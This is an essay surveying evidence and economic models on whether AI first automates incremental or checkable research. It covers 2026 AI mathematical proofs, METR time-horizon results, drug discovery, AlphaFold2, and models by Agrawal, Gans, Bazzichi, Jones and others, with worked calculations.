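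The release also includes a 62-page proof by the model that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. The question about fractions stayed open because nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions by a suitable kind of formula. The model's proof does not use such a definition, which looks more like a new approach, though it too relies heavily on existing theory.

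Roman Sauer, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, recognised one of his own techniques in the October papers. The technique replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of changing systems. The model had used it to solve two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart", and he calls the solutions "deeply creative". Economists who measure novelty by the distance between combined ideas would have to call this radical, but it would not qualify under a definition that requires a new principle, because the principle was Sauer's.

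*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, made with the company's Claude models. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean and also covers a more general version of the hypothesis. The next day, the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis as it was already stated in the library. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, but this proof took months of repeated work under Alpöge's expert guidance.

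Nobody can yet say how original the proof is. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and the Lean check confirms that the argument is correct but doesn't show why it works. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio says it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. This suggests recombination on an enormous scale, but a proof of that length could easily contain a new principle that nobody has noticed yet.

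The proof of the Riemann hypothesis answers a worry about selection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says one could previously ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. People had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a sign of very capable AI. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which is close to the rival hypothesis about checkability.

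A human attempt on the same theorem shows how much time a formal check can save. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, a specialist, had already been reading it for months. About eight hours after the draft went online, Vakil added that several readers had used AI models to find problems in it. The machine-written proof was vastly longer but took about a day to check because it was in Lean.

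The mathematical results are strong evidence against the view that AI is limited to incremental work until late in its development. They suggest that AI advanced so early in mathematics mainly because the work can be checked. They don't show that AI can do without human ideas, because it had fifty years of methods from number theory to draw on.

### Who chose the problems?

People had posed all of these problems. In August 2026, before the largest results, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported that AI's greatest successes in mathematics had been answers to some of the hundreds of questions Paul Erdős left. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, describes the usual procedure with some irony. Someone finds an open problem that a respected mathematician liked enough to write down and publicise, pastes it into a language model with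 a few words of encouragement, and waits an hour or two.

Good new questions are hard to produce, and Lean doesn't help with that. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) points out that anyone can ask for the 10^10^10th digit of pi, but the answer would probably teach nobody anything. Mathematicians have a limited supply of questions that are likely to lead to further insight, and AI is now using them up faster than people replace them.

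It can take years to learn whether a question was a good one, because its value depends on what the attempts to answer it lead to. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) wants mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to their subject instead of asking what will happen. Scott Aaronson, who published the essay, describes choosing which mathematics is interesting as a final stronghold for human mathematicians.

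That fits the checkability view, but the fit may be misleading. The companies mostly asked their models to solve famous problems because those make the best demonstrations, so the record reflects what people requested more than whether AI could pose a fruitful question.

### Can AI propose research worth doing?

Studies of research ideas test this more directly, though not in mathematics. In a 2025 study by Si and colleagues, experts judged AI-generated ideas more novel than human ones but slightly less feasible. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) examined this trade-off in more detail. Five AI methods proposed up to five ideas on each of 40 scientific topics, and three language models scored every idea from 1 to 10.

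Yu and colleagues' own method first reads up to 20 papers on a topic and turns them into a map of connected concepts. The model then develops an idea by editing the map, for example by joining two unconnected concepts through a new one, or by applying the relation between one pair of concepts to another pair. Averages for three of the methods, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, were as follows.

| Method | Originality | Feasibility |
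|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, which reads no papers when it forms ideas | 4.69 | 7.90 |
| Yu and colleagues' method | 6.75 | 4.97 |
| A method whose instructions ask for unconventional ideas | 7.16 | 4.37 |

None of the five methods led on both scores, and the special editing moves showed no consistent advantage over letting the model revise its idea freely. A language model can be made to suggest unusual ideas largely by asking for them, but it is harder to find unusual ideas that would also work. This gives the novelty view some support, because suggestions seem less likely to work as they get stranger. The experts' ratings in Si and colleagues' study show the same pattern.

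The scores deserve limited trust. When Yu and colleagues compared their AI judges with experts on the earlier proposals, the rank correlations were only 0.36 to 0.39, where 1 would mean complete agreement. No humans rated the new ideas. Originality is thus hard to score automatically, even in a study designed to do so.

Yu and colleagues also had an agent carry out some of the ideas. On nine biomedical machine-learning tasks, they compared each entry's result with those of six others, for a total of 54 comparisons per entry. The human reference solution won 39 (72.2%) and their system won 35 (64.8%), more than any other AI entry. A difference of four comparisons, with one run per task, is too small to show that people have better ideas. The benchmark's organisers have since rebuilt six of the tasks, so the ranking could also change. Because the tasks came with data and a fixed measure of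 success, they tested the ability to find a better method but not a better question.

### Tasks that are hard to score

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried to measure progress on both sides of this divide. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On largely software tasks, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling about every 3.6 months. On new and harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

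METR also included tasks without a simple right answer. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged whether the designs were useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports the results of both tasks. Together with the mathematical results, these tasks cover all four combinations of novelty and checkability.

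| | A computer can score the result quickly | Scoring needs human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar kind of work** | Coding and optimisation: models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested | Scoring philosophical arguments: models did worse than people |
| **Needs a new idea or method** | Open problems in mathematics: 32 of the 100 most discussed resolved in six months | Designing new tests of AI: METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful |

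Results differ much more between columns than between rows, as one would expect if checkability mattered more. Models are worse than people at judging arguments, which is ordinary work for a philosopher and requires no invention, yet they are solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades. However, most cells contain a single kind of task, nobody matched the tasks for difficulty, and assigning a task to a row is a judgement. Models are still behind on tasks that are hard to score, though METR finds that they are improving.

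Money and attention could explain part of the difference. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and notes that AI companies deliberately targeted both. If they had put as much effort into philosophy, the gap might be smaller. But some of the extra effort is itself a result of checkability, because automatic checking makes these subjects well suited to reinforcement learning.

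### Drugs

Drug development is a harder test because no quick score reliably predicts whether a drug will work. Researchers first look for a molecule that acts on a target, usually a protein involved in the disease. They test it in cells and animals, then run several rounds of trials in people. Most of this work takes years, whether the drug is a new kind of molecule or a close relative of an old one.

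In the best-known study of AI and drug novelty, Lou and Wu (2021) used patents and job postings to estimate each pharmaceutical firm's AI capability, and related this to the new drug-target combinations that the firm brought to preclinical testing. AI capability was associated with more discoveries. The association was strongest for drugs of medium chemical novelty, and weaker for entirely new molecules and for "me-too" drugs, which closely resemble existing ones. Firms chose how much to invest in AI, so the pattern may partly reflect other differences between them. The data also predate today's language models, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

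Neither hypothesis explains the whole pattern. All drugs face the same slow trials, so the speed of final testing can't explain why AI helped with some kinds more than others. The weaker effect on entirely new molecules supports the novelty hypothesis. But if incremental work went first, me-too drugs should have gained most, and they didn't. Chemists may already know how to vary a familiar molecule, which would leave AI little to add.

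Novelty may also have made AI less useful by making the quick score less reliable. The AI that firms used at the time mostly predicted how a molecule would behave from data on molecules already tested. The less a candidate resembles those molecules, the less reliable the prediction, and the firm learns whether it was right only in the laboratory. Bazzichi and colleagues cite Lou and Wu and a later study, Tranchero (2024), for the finding that AI speeds up drug discovery most at firms with deep knowledge of the field, because those firms can filter out false positives. In effect, people with that knowledge were compensating for unreliable predictions. If this is right, novelty and checkability are harder to separate in drugs than in mathematics, where an unfamiliar proof gets the same check as a familiar one.

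A widely cited 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers reported large gains from AI in materials discovery, but MIT disavowed it in 2025, so it is not evidence for either view.

### Proteins and the direction of research

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 on the shapes that biologists had already measured, and in 2021 and 2022 the company published predictions for nearly all known proteins.

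Predicting protein shapes had most of the properties that favour early automation. The goal was clear, many solved examples existed, and a regular contest scored teams' predictions against shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Human researchers invented AlphaFold2's method, and the program then applied it to one protein after another. In logic synthesis, too, people's inventions turned a difficult job into a routine one.

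According to Bazzichi and colleagues, Hill and Stein (2026) found that after AlphaFold2 was introduced, basic research on proteins with no previous structural information increased relative to basic research on proteins that already had some. AI had automated structure prediction, and scientists used the predictions to study less explored proteins.

Of the studies of scientists' behaviour discussed here, this one provides the strongest evidence of cause and effect. AlphaFold2 gave researchers much more new information about one group of proteins than about the other, so comparing the two removes the effect of anything that influenced all proteins equally, such as a general rise in funding. The comparison still depends on the assumption that research on the two groups would have developed in parallel without AlphaFold2. A relative increase also doesn't show how much research grew in total,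 since some of it may have shifted from the other group.

Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use AI publish more papers, but on a narrower range of topics, which appears to point the other way. This finding comes from natural science papers from 1980 to 2025 and, unlike Hill and Stein's comparison, is only an association. Bazzichi and colleagues connect the narrowing to the streetlight effect, named after the person who looks for lost keys under the lamp because the light is better there. AI works best where data are plentiful, so it can attract researchers to subjects that others have already studied thoroughly. If many of them use similar tools, they may also duplicate one another's work.

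The two findings are compatible if scientists choose subjects where AI can help. Most AI tools need existing data, so they make well-studied subjects more attractive. But AlphaFold2 produced usable information about proteins that had none, which made neglected proteins easier to study. Neither study measures whether AI can do novel work, so they are only indirect evidence on the choice between novelty and checkability. They suggest that an AI system can automate a routine step and still push people toward more novel research, if its predictions are accurate enough to use where no measurements exist.

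## What do economic models predict about who does novel research, and how much?

AlphaFold2 seems to have drawn biologists toward neglected proteins, while scientists who use AI cover a narrower range of topics overall. Economists have built models that allow for either outcome. Most of these models treat novelty as distance from existing knowledge, and several represent knowledge in the same way.

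### Questions on a line

*A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2021) represents all the questions in a field as points on a line, with similar questions close together. Each question has a single number as its answer. The answers drift randomly along the line (as a Brownian motion), so neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers. Proteins behave roughly like this, since those with similar amino-acid sequences usually have similar shapes.

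Anyone who knows one answer can therefore guess at others. Beyond the last known question, the uncertainty of a guess, measured by its variance, equals the distance d from that question. Between two known questions a distance X apart, there is information on both sides, so the variance is smaller:

variance = d × (X − d) / X

In this model, knowledge is valuable because it improves decisions. Acting on a guess is worth 1 − variance/q on average, where q is the variance above which doing nothing is better. If people know a single answer, they act only on questions within a distance q of it.

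Suppose a researcher now answers a question at distance d beyond the edge of what people know. The variance in the new gap averages d/6, so each question in it is worth 1 − d/(6q) on average. The value of the discovery is

V = d × (1 − d / (6q)),

as long as the gap is no wider than 4q. With q = 1, a discovery at distance 1 is worth 0.83, one at distance 3 is worth 1.5, and one at distance 4 is worth 1.33. The best distance is always 3q. A closer discovery helps with few new questions, while a more distant one leaves a gap in which guesses are poor. Filling an existing gap can be worth even more. If two known questions lie 6q apart, an answer halfway between them is worth about 1.85q.

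Distant questions also cost more to answer, because the researcher has to search a wider range of possible answers. Researchers who expand knowledge therefore stop short of 3q. Carnehl and Schneider show that a patient funder may still want "moonshots", discoveries further from existing knowledge than is best in the short run, because later researchers can fill in the gap. This holds when research is neither very cheap nor very expensive. To get moonshots, the funder has to reward success. Making research cheaper isn't enough, since even researchers who pay nothing would go only as far as 3q.

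Placing research questions along a single line suits a mature field in which everyone agrees on what the questions are, but something like the first microprocessor is harder to place. Carnehl and Schneider cover discoveries that open a new field only in an appendix.

### Who gets the distant questions?

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, use a simplified version of this picture to ask how a manager should divide questions among people and AI. Routine workers apply existing knowledge, as a paralegal applies precedent. "Geniuses", who may be people or AI systems, can work out an exact answer to any question, but the effort rises with distance. The value of an answer at distance d is

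routine worker: 1 − d/q, or 0 beyond distance q

human genius: 1 − η × d²

AI genius: 1 − η_AI × d²

where η and η_AI measure how quickly the effort rises. With q = 0.3, η = 1 and η_AI = 3, the values are as follows.

| Distance | Routine worker | AI | Human genius | Human lead over AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.41 |

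Suppose a company has one human genius, unlimited AI, and two questions, at distances 0.1 and 0.45. If the person takes the near question and AI takes the far one, the answers are worth 0.99 + 0.39 = 1.38. If they swap, the answers are worth 0.80 + 0.97 = 1.77. The person is better at both questions, but the lead is

(η_AI − η) × d² = 2d²,

which grows with distance. The manager gets the most out of scarce people by giving them the most distant questions.

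To see how AI changes the division of work, suppose questions arrive evenly at all distances up to 0.5, routine workers are plentiful, and human geniuses have time for a fifth of the questions. Before AI arrives, the manager gains most by assigning the geniuses to questions near distance 0.3, where routine workers become useless but the effort needed to answer is still modest. Agrawal and colleagues then distinguish a short run, in which contracts and habits keep routine workers on their existing questions, from a long run, in which the manager can reassign everything.

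| Distance | Before AI | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.28 | Routine workers | Routine workers | AI |
| 0.28 to 0.38 | Human geniuses | AI | AI |
| 0.38 to 0.40 | Nobody | AI | AI |
| 0.40 to 0.50 | Nobody | Human geniuses | Human geniuses |

The paper is slightly inconsistent about the short run. In its formal result, human geniuses stay within their earlier range of questions. That range already filled their time, so they could not move at all. But solving the manager's problem as the paper sets it up gives the solution in the table, which also matches the paper's summary of the result.

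In the short run, the model predicts that AI starts on questions at middle distances, where human experts used to work, while routine workers keep their jobs. This is the opposite of the usual claim that incremental work is automated first. Routine workers keep their jobs because of contracts and habits. At distance 0.1, AI is already worth 0.97 to the company and a routine worker only 0.67, so the manager would otherwise replace the routine worker at once.

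In the long run, AI completely displaces routine workers if η_AI is at most 1/q², or about 11 here. If AI were much less efficient, with an η_AI of 16, routine workers would keep the questions at distances between 0.21 and 0.3. AI would still take over the most familiar questions, because they require almost no effort from it.

Agrawal and Gans continued the argument in a policy essay, which Wladawsky-Berger (2026) summarises. They expect AI to substitute mainly for human geniuses at first. They add that companies may be unable to test what AI proposes, a limit that the model lacks. Until they can, "much of the new problem-solving capacity sits idle". Later, as the cost of solving hard problems falls, companies will take on some that used to be too difficult or too small to be worthwhile.

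### If AI handles distance better than people

Agrawal and colleagues assume that η_AI is at least as large as η, so AI's effort rises with distance at least as fast as people's. They point out that the squared terms matter little, since the broad conclusions also hold if effort rises linearly with distance. But the conclusions depend heavily on which of the two parameters is larger.

Suppose instead that η_AI is 0.5 and η is still 1. At distance 0.45, AI is worth 0.90 and a person 0.80, while at distance 0.1 they are almost equal, at 0.995 and 0.99. AI is better everywhere, so a manager with unlimited AI would not need human geniuses. If AI has time for only one of the two questions, giving it the far one and a person the near one yields 0.90 + 0.99 = 1.89, while the reverse yields 0.995 + 0.80 = 1.79. The manager would therefore give AI the novel questions and leave the familiar ones to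 people.

The prediction that people move to the frontier is therefore close to an assumption. The model's conclusions follow from it, but the model provides no independent reason to believe it. Agrawal and colleagues say only that AI may need more resources than top human experts do when working far from established knowledge. This was a reasonable guess in 2025, but the mathematical results of 2026 make it doubtful for problems with checkable solutions.

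### Computing or problems?

In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, a comment on the paper, Garicano (2025) asks what will be scarce once AI is abundant. If valuable problems outnumber the computers available to work on them, computing time has a price, and people remain useful because they save some of it. If there is more computing than problems and AI can work without people, the price of computing falls to zero. People who know less than AI then lose their work, and the income goes to whoever owns the problems. But if every problem still needs a person to make a judgement or take responsibility, human time is the bottleneck and all the income goes to labour, although wages move closer together because free AI makes deep knowledge less of an advantage.

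Garicano's example of the last case is radiology. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, and a year later AI models beat radiologists on some benchmarks. Demand for radiologists has since reached a record high, and so have their wages. Real cases vary more than those in benchmarks, and liability rules keep a person involved in each one.

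The supply of problems can also grow. Garicano calls the cost of turning a messy need into a task that AI can attempt its "packaging cost", C. It covers specifying the job, supplying the data and verifying the result. Suppose each solved problem is worth 1 and AI solves a share z of them by itself. Companies will create new tasks as long as C is less than z, and computing then earns

price of computing = z − C.

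If AI solves 80% of problems and packaging costs 0.3, computing earns 0.5 per problem. People who save computing time also earn something. If packaging costs 0.9 instead, nobody creates new tasks.

The packaging cost in Garicano's model comes largely from stating a goal and a way to test the result, the same things that are decisive under the rival hypothesis about checkability. The model has no measure of novelty, so a familiar task that is hard to specify and check would stay out of AI's reach, as writing the specification for a product's next version mostly has.

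### AI that fills in gaps

*Genius on Demand* concerns who answers a given question, while *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) concerns which questions scientists choose when the people who use their results have AI. Gans assumes that AI can only interpolate. For example, if researchers know what a drug does at doses of 10 and 50 milligrams, AI can predict its effect at 30 but not at 100. In the model, AI perfectly answers any question between two whose answers are known, provided those two are no further apart than AI's range, R. If they are further apart, AI doesn't help at all.

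A discovery at distance d from existing knowledge is worth d if d is at most R, because AI can then answer every question in the new gap. If d is greater than R, the discovery is worth d × (1 − d/(6q)), as in Carnehl and Schneider's model. If q = 1 and research is almost free, a scientist without AI would choose distance 3 and get a value of 1.5.

| AI's range | Value of a discovery at the edge of that range | Scientist's choice |
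|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, less than 1.5 | Ignore AI and choose distance 3 |
| 2 | 2, more than 1.5 | Distance 2, less novel than before |
| 4 | 4, more than 1.5 | Distance 4, more novel than before |

Weak AI doesn't change how scientists behave. With moderate AI (a range between 1.5q and 3q), they "work to the AI" and become less ambitious. Only strong AI makes them bolder. Gans imagines drug-trial researchers who would normally raise the dose by 50–70% between tests. They would ignore AI that can bridge steps of 10–15% and shorten their steps to suit AI that can bridge 30–40%. They would take longer steps than usual only if AI could bridge more than about 60%.

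Discoveries can become less novel and still be worth more. In the middle row, the scientist's discovery is worth 2 instead of 1.5 because AI can answer everything in the gap. A patient funder would still prefer more distant discoveries for somewhat longer than the scientist does, because they leave more for later researchers to build on.

Gans adds that the middle case arises only if research costs are low enough, but this condition seems unnecessary. When AI's range just reaches the distance a scientist would have chosen without AI, it makes that discovery more valuable at no extra cost. If AI's range were slightly shorter, the scientist would choose a slightly shorter distance to keep most of this gain. This argument holds at any level of research costs, so the dip in novelty may be more general than the paper claims.

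Interpolation also makes bridging old gaps more attractive. If the distance between two known questions is more than AI's range but at most twice that range, a single answer halfway between them lets AI cover the whole gap. Gans thinks capable AI strengthens the case for funding moonshots because later researchers can connect them to the rest of knowledge in fewer steps.

In the current version of the paper, Gans also considers AI that helps scientists themselves, and finds that it favours consolidation because it lowers the cost of research inside established areas. Which effect is stronger in a real field depends on whether scientists or the users of their results gain more from AI.

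Gans (2025), in *Growth in AI Knowledge*, extends the analysis to economic growth. AI with a modest range encourages incremental research, which packs known answers more densely and can raise growth when ideas are getting harder to find. AI with a wide range encourages exploration, which spreads knowledge more thinly and can slow growth. In an earlier abstract of the paper, Gans concluded the opposite, that exploration accelerates long-run growth and incremental research dampens it. In both versions, wide-ranging AI leads to more novel research, so this prediction seems more reliable than any claim about whether the economy benefits.

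Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, also find that AI can help or hurt research productivity, but for a different reason. In their model, AI condenses existing knowledge and people recombine the result into new ideas. Condensing saves effort but discards some information that would have been useful later. Better AI raises research productivity when knowledge is very scarce or very abundant, but can lower it at levels in between.

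### What researchers do with the time they save

AI may also change which projects researchers choose simply by saving them time. Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, assume that AI saves time without causing more mistakes. In their model, a researcher explores an idea for a fixed time, learns how valuable it is, and then either drops it or develops it for publication. The best policy is the one that yields the most value per month over many projects.

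In a simple example, half of all ideas are worth 10 and the other half are worth 4, and developing one takes four months. A researcher who develops only the good ideas averages 5 in value and two months of development per idea explored. One who develops every idea averages 7 and spends four months on each.

| Months to explore / months to develop | Value per month, developing everything | Value per month, developing only the good ideas |
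|---|---|---|
| 8 / 4 | 7/12 = 0.58 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| 2 / 4 | 7/6 = 1.17 | 5/4 = 1.25 |
| 2 / 1 | 7/3 = 2.33 | 5/2.5 = 2.00 |

When exploration is slow, the researcher publishes everything. If AI shortens exploration to two months, the researcher does better to drop the weaker ideas and look for new ones. If AI also cuts the time needed to prepare a publication, the weaker ideas are worth publishing again. Duede and colleagues prove that both effects hold in a much wider range of cases.

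They also find that saving time in either of these stages makes researchers polish each paper less and move on sooner, because their time has become more valuable. Researchers become more thorough only if AI speeds up the optional work itself, such as follow-up experiments.

These results concern the value of projects, not their novelty, so they don't directly predict more or less radical research. Fast simulators, which shorten the exploration stage, should let engineers drop mediocre designs early and hold out for better ones. But the model assumes that exploration reveals a project's full value. The value of a new type of transistor may take years of development to become clear, and a team that quickly drops designs that look weak could easily drop it too.

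### Faster rivals

Scientists in Gans's model don't worry that somebody will make their discovery obsolete. In the model by Bazzichi and colleagues, this worry can reverse the effect of AI. Companies combine ideas at a distance of their choosing. A successful company earns monopoly profits until the next innovation replaces its own, and gets nothing afterwards. A company's best distance satisfies

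h = s + (u/e) × H/(r + H).

The terms are easiest to understand as the effects of choosing a slightly greater distance:

- h is the percentage gain in knowledge, and so in profit, if the company succeeds.
- s is the percentage fall in its chance of success.
- The last term is the percentage loss in the value of the monopoly, because a bolder success gives rivals more to build on.

In the last term, u measures how many more openings a bolder success creates for others, and e measures how much companies doing research hinder one another. H is the number of innovations a year in the whole economy, and r is the interest rate.

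AI reduces s because, in this model, it helps most with distant combinations. It also raises H, because rivals use AI too and cheaper research attracts more of them. A higher H weakens the incentive to take risks, because profits disappear sooner on average. With r at 5%, H/(r + H) rises from 0.5 to 0.67 if the average time between innovations falls from 20 years to ten.

Solving the equations with the paper's baseline numbers shows how the two effects compare. The baseline sets u/e to 1.

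| Share of research tasks that AI does | Lost chance of success (s) | Loss from rivals | Total | Chosen distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.00 | 0.21 | 1.21 | 0.10 |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| 80% | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.193 |
| Almost all | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.191 |

The distance peaks when AI does about 80% of the tasks. In the baseline, automation up to that point nearly doubles the distance, and the subsequent decline, which Bazzichi and colleagues emphasise, is only about 1%.

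The paper also uses numbers that make the threat from rivals greater, so that u/e is above 3. The distance then peaks when AI does about 25% of the tasks. Solving the equations again shows that it falls from 0.15 at the peak to less than 0.04 when AI does almost everything, well below the 0.10 that companies choose without AI. The model is thus compatible with either a negligible or a very large retreat from radical research. The paper's numbers are illustrative, so they don't show which is more realistic.

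The reversal also requires that bolder successes create more openings for rivals. If u is zero, the last term vanishes and more automation always leads companies to choose greater distances. Bolder successes plausibly do create more openings when the invention is something like a new transistor, which other companies can use in many designs. But the original inventor may collect royalties on those designs, and the model assumes it can't. Bazzichi and colleagues suggest that longer or stronger protection for innovators could encourage more radical work.

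Faster innovation can make up for smaller steps. In the second set of numbers, knowledge keeps growing faster until AI does about 70% of the tasks, long after companies have begun to choose closer combinations. Companies may still be too cautious from society's point of view, because they ignore what others will gain by building on their discoveries. Bazzichi and colleagues show that, holding the amount of research fixed, slightly more distant combinations would raise welfare if one discovery increases the stock of knowledge by less than about 172%, and few real discoveries come near that limit.

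### The assumption behind each answer

| Model | What AI is good at | Prediction about novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | The same questions as human experts, but its effort rises at least as fast with distance | People move to the most distant questions |
| Gans | Filling gaps between known answers | Research first becomes less novel as AI improves, then more novel |
| Bazzichi and colleagues | Combining ideas, with the largest help for distant ones | Usually more novel at first, then possibly less |
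| Duede and colleagues | Saving time at one stage of a project | No direct prediction; choosiness depends on the stage |

In the first row, reversing the assumption reverses the answer. Gans's result depends mostly on the range of AI, because scientists would have no reason to shorten their steps if AI could also extrapolate. Bazzichi and colleagues assume that AI helps most with distant combinations, which pushes companies outward. Competition then determines whether they come back.

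Each assumption describes some real systems better than others. AlphaFold2 is the standard example of interpolation. Gans notes that structural biologists have since turned to large complexes and flexible regions, where its predictions are weak, and this looks like working at the edge of AI's range. The USC program for radio circuits doesn't look like interpolation, because it moved far from its starting shape with only a simulator to guide it. OpenAI's model applied one of Roman Sauer's techniques to two problems that Sauer considered very far apart, which is close to what Bazzichi and colleagues assume. The Lam Research study of etching supports the assumption in *Genius on Demand*, at least for older algorithms, because engineers did better than the algorithms while the target was still far away.

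None of these four models separates novelty from the difficulty of checking a result, but the distinction is easy to add to *Genius on Demand*. Suppose η_AI is 0.5 for questions whose answers a program can check and 3 for all others, while η for people is always 1. At distance 0.45, people are then 0.10 worse than AI on the checkable question and 0.41 better on the other. A manager would assign distant questions to AI in fields like mathematics and to people in fields where only experience can settle the answer. The parameters are invented, but the pattern resembles what METR and the mathematicians have observed. To test it properly, economists would have to estimate how quickly the work of people and AI gets worse with distance in both kinds of field.

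## How much faster does research go if only the incremental tasks are automated?

*Genius on Demand* and similar models concern who should work on which question. But a real project consists of many tasks, and it isn't finished until all of them are done. If AI takes over only the incremental tasks, the project's speed depends largely on how long people take to do the rest.

### Share, cost and bottlenecks

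The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, considers a research team with a fixed budget and many tasks. Three numbers determine how much machines speed it up:

- γ is the share of tasks that machines can do (here it is not a probability of success).
- C is the machines' cost advantage on those tasks, meaning how many times more work a dollar buys from a machine than from a person. At C = 1, machines only break even.
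- θ measures the strength of bottlenecks and is below zero. The lower it is, the more the weakest tasks hold back the rest.

The rate of progress is a kind of average of r, the output of each task:

progress = (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

With θ = 1 this would be the ordinary average. With θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as θ falls further the average approaches the smallest r. Suppose a project has two tasks with an output of 1 each, and a machine raises the output of one task to a million. The ordinary average rises to about 500,000, but the harmonic mean rises only to almost 2, and the smallest output is still 1.

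To find the speed-up, let a unit of work cost 1 if a person does it and 1/C if a machine does. The team makes the fastest progress if it spends an amount proportional to c^ε on each task, where c is the cost of a unit of that task and ε = θ/(θ − 1). Putting these amounts into the formula for progress gives

progress = budget × (average of c^ε)^(−1/ε).

A share 1 − γ of the tasks has c = 1, and a share γ has c = 1/C. The speed-up over machines that only break even is therefore

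speed-up = [(1 − γ) + γ × C^(−ε)]^(−1/ε).

Jones gives an equivalent formula based on machines' share of the budget, which equals γ when machines break even. In one of the paper's examples, machines start with a third of the budget and become infinitely productive. With θ = −1, progress speeds up by a factor of (2/3)^(−2) = 2.25, and the formula above gives the same result for γ = 1/3.

If machines can do 80% of the tasks, the speed-ups are as follows.

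| Machines' cost advantage (C) | Weaker bottlenecks (θ = −0.5) | θ = −1 | Nearly absolute bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 19 | 13 | 4.8 |
| Unlimited | 125 | 25 | 5 |

Improving the machines soon stops helping much unless they also take over more tasks. With θ = −1 and 80% of tasks automated, going from a hundredfold cost advantage to an unlimited one roughly doubles the speed-up, from 13 times to 25 times. If machines with an unlimited cost advantage could do 90% of the tasks, the speed-up would be 100 times.

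The formula has no term for novelty, so a familiar task that nobody knows how to score can delay a project as much as one that needs an invention.

### How strong are the bottlenecks?

Jones's best evidence on θ comes from earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, in which they estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. Every estimate was below zero, and the median was about −1. They based these estimates on differences among the people on a team, so the figure may not carry over exactly to AI.

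Jones also points out that a computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix for a statistical analysis, which would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. Another economist, Charles Jones, adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that people must still decide which matrix to invert. By contrast, Bazzichi and colleagues combine research tasks in a way that corresponds to θ = 0, where unlimited machines produce an unlimited speed-up whatever share of tasks is automated, so their model leaves out the ceiling that matters most here.

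The speed-up of 25 at θ = −1 comes from multiplying two factors of five. Once machines do 80% of the tasks at almost no cost, the team can spend its whole budget on the other 20%, so those tasks get five times as much work as before. The other factor comes from the harmonic mean, which divides by a sum over all tasks. The automated tasks now add almost nothing to that sum, which alone cuts it to about a fifth.

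Doing more work on the remaining tasks requires moving money and people to them, which is often difficult. In a talk published as the San Francisco Fed's *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Benjamin Jones describes a study of researchers who changed subject. The further they moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new papers and patents had, and this penalty grew between the 1970s and the 2010s. An engineer who has spent years tuning chip layouts may therefore not be much help in inventing a transistor.

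If the budget can't be reallocated between tasks, research goes 5 times as fast instead of 25. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, a job goes 1/(1 − γ) times as fast if a share γ of it becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before.

In another calculation, Jones assumes that a third of the research budget goes to equipment and other non-labour costs. With θ = −1, AI would then have to take over about half of researchers' current tasks to speed up research tenfold, no matter how good it was at them. If it took over only a quarter, research would speed up at most fourfold, even if AI were infinitely productive at those tasks. Jones expects much larger gains in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all of the work is thinking, than in drug development or particle physics, which depend on experiments.

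### A chip project on the calendar

Krishna and colleagues predict that teams using systems like Design Conductor will tape out the most complex chips in 3 to 6 months, instead of the current 18 to 36. The forecast comes from a company that makes such a system, and the designs it has published are far smaller than those chips.

A sixfold cut removes five sixths of the calendar time, or 20 months of a 24-month project. If verification takes 60% of the design cycle, as Zang and colleagues estimate, it accounts for 14.4 of those months. Making every other step instantaneous would leave 14.4 months, a speed-up of only 1.7. To reach four months, verification itself would have to go at least

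14.4 / 4 = 3.6 times as fast.

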